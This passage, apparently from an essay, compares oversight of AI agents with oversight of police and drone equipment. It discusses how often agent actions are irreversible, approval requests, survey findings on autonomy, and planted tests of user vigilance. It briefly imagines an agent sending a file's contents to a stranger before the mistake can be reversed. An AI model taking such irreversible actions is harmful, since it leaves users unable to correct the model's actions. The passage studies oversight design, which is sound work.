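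Agents also have advantages that police equipment lacks, because software can log each command exactly, rerun it in an isolated copy and often restore the files afterwards. Police cannot undo a gunpoint stop, and if they film someone's garden, deleting the video does not undo the filming. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If users had to approve only those, they would get about one request for every 125 actions.

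That estimate may be inaccurate, because Anthropic's own model classified the actions and could not see everything that happened afterwards. Even at that low rate, an agent that took 100 actions would have a 55% chance of taking at least one it could not reverse, if the actions were independent. Someone also has to notice a mistake in time to reverse it, and restoring a file does not help if the agent has already sent its contents to a stranger.

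Wu and colleagues surveyed people about what would justify more autonomy, and more than half of the responses were requests for agents with firm limits, visible actions or reversible actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that permission requests show whether the user can recover from the action. A pilot deciding whether to launch a drone gets no equivalent information.

Planted tests are also much easier to run with AI agents. A company can show a user a dangerous command and cancel it whatever the user decides, so the test takes only a few seconds of the user's attention. A police department that plants a false alert has to be certain that no armed officer acts on it.
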